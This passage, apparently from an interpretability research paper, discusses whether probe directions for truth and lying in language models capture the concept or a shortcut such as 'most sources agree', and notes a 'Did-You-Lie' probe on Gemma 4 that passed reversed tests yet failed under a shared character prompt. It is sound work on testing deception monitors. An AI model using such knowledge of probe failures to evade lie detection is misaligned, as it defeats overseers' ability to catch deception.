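| A flexible map that does the task itself | untouched | untouched | untouched | weakened | weakened |

The entries for a mixed direction assume that the researcher also checks whether a swap disturbs other attributes, as RAVEL does. A direction that contains only slightly more of the concept than of the shortcut can still pass a test on missing combinations.

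None of these tests rules out the row of constant shortcuts, because none varies them. For example, a truth dataset might contain only settled facts on which nearly all published sources agree. A direction for "most sources agree with this" would then match the truth for every city, template and negation. Adding common misconceptions could separate the two, since many sources repeat them although they are false. But this would remove only one shortcut, and other attributes, such as the language of the statements, may still never vary. Researchers can easily miss such a shortcut, as with the Did-You-Lie probe, which passed all three reversed tests on Gemma 4 but still failed under the shared character prompt.
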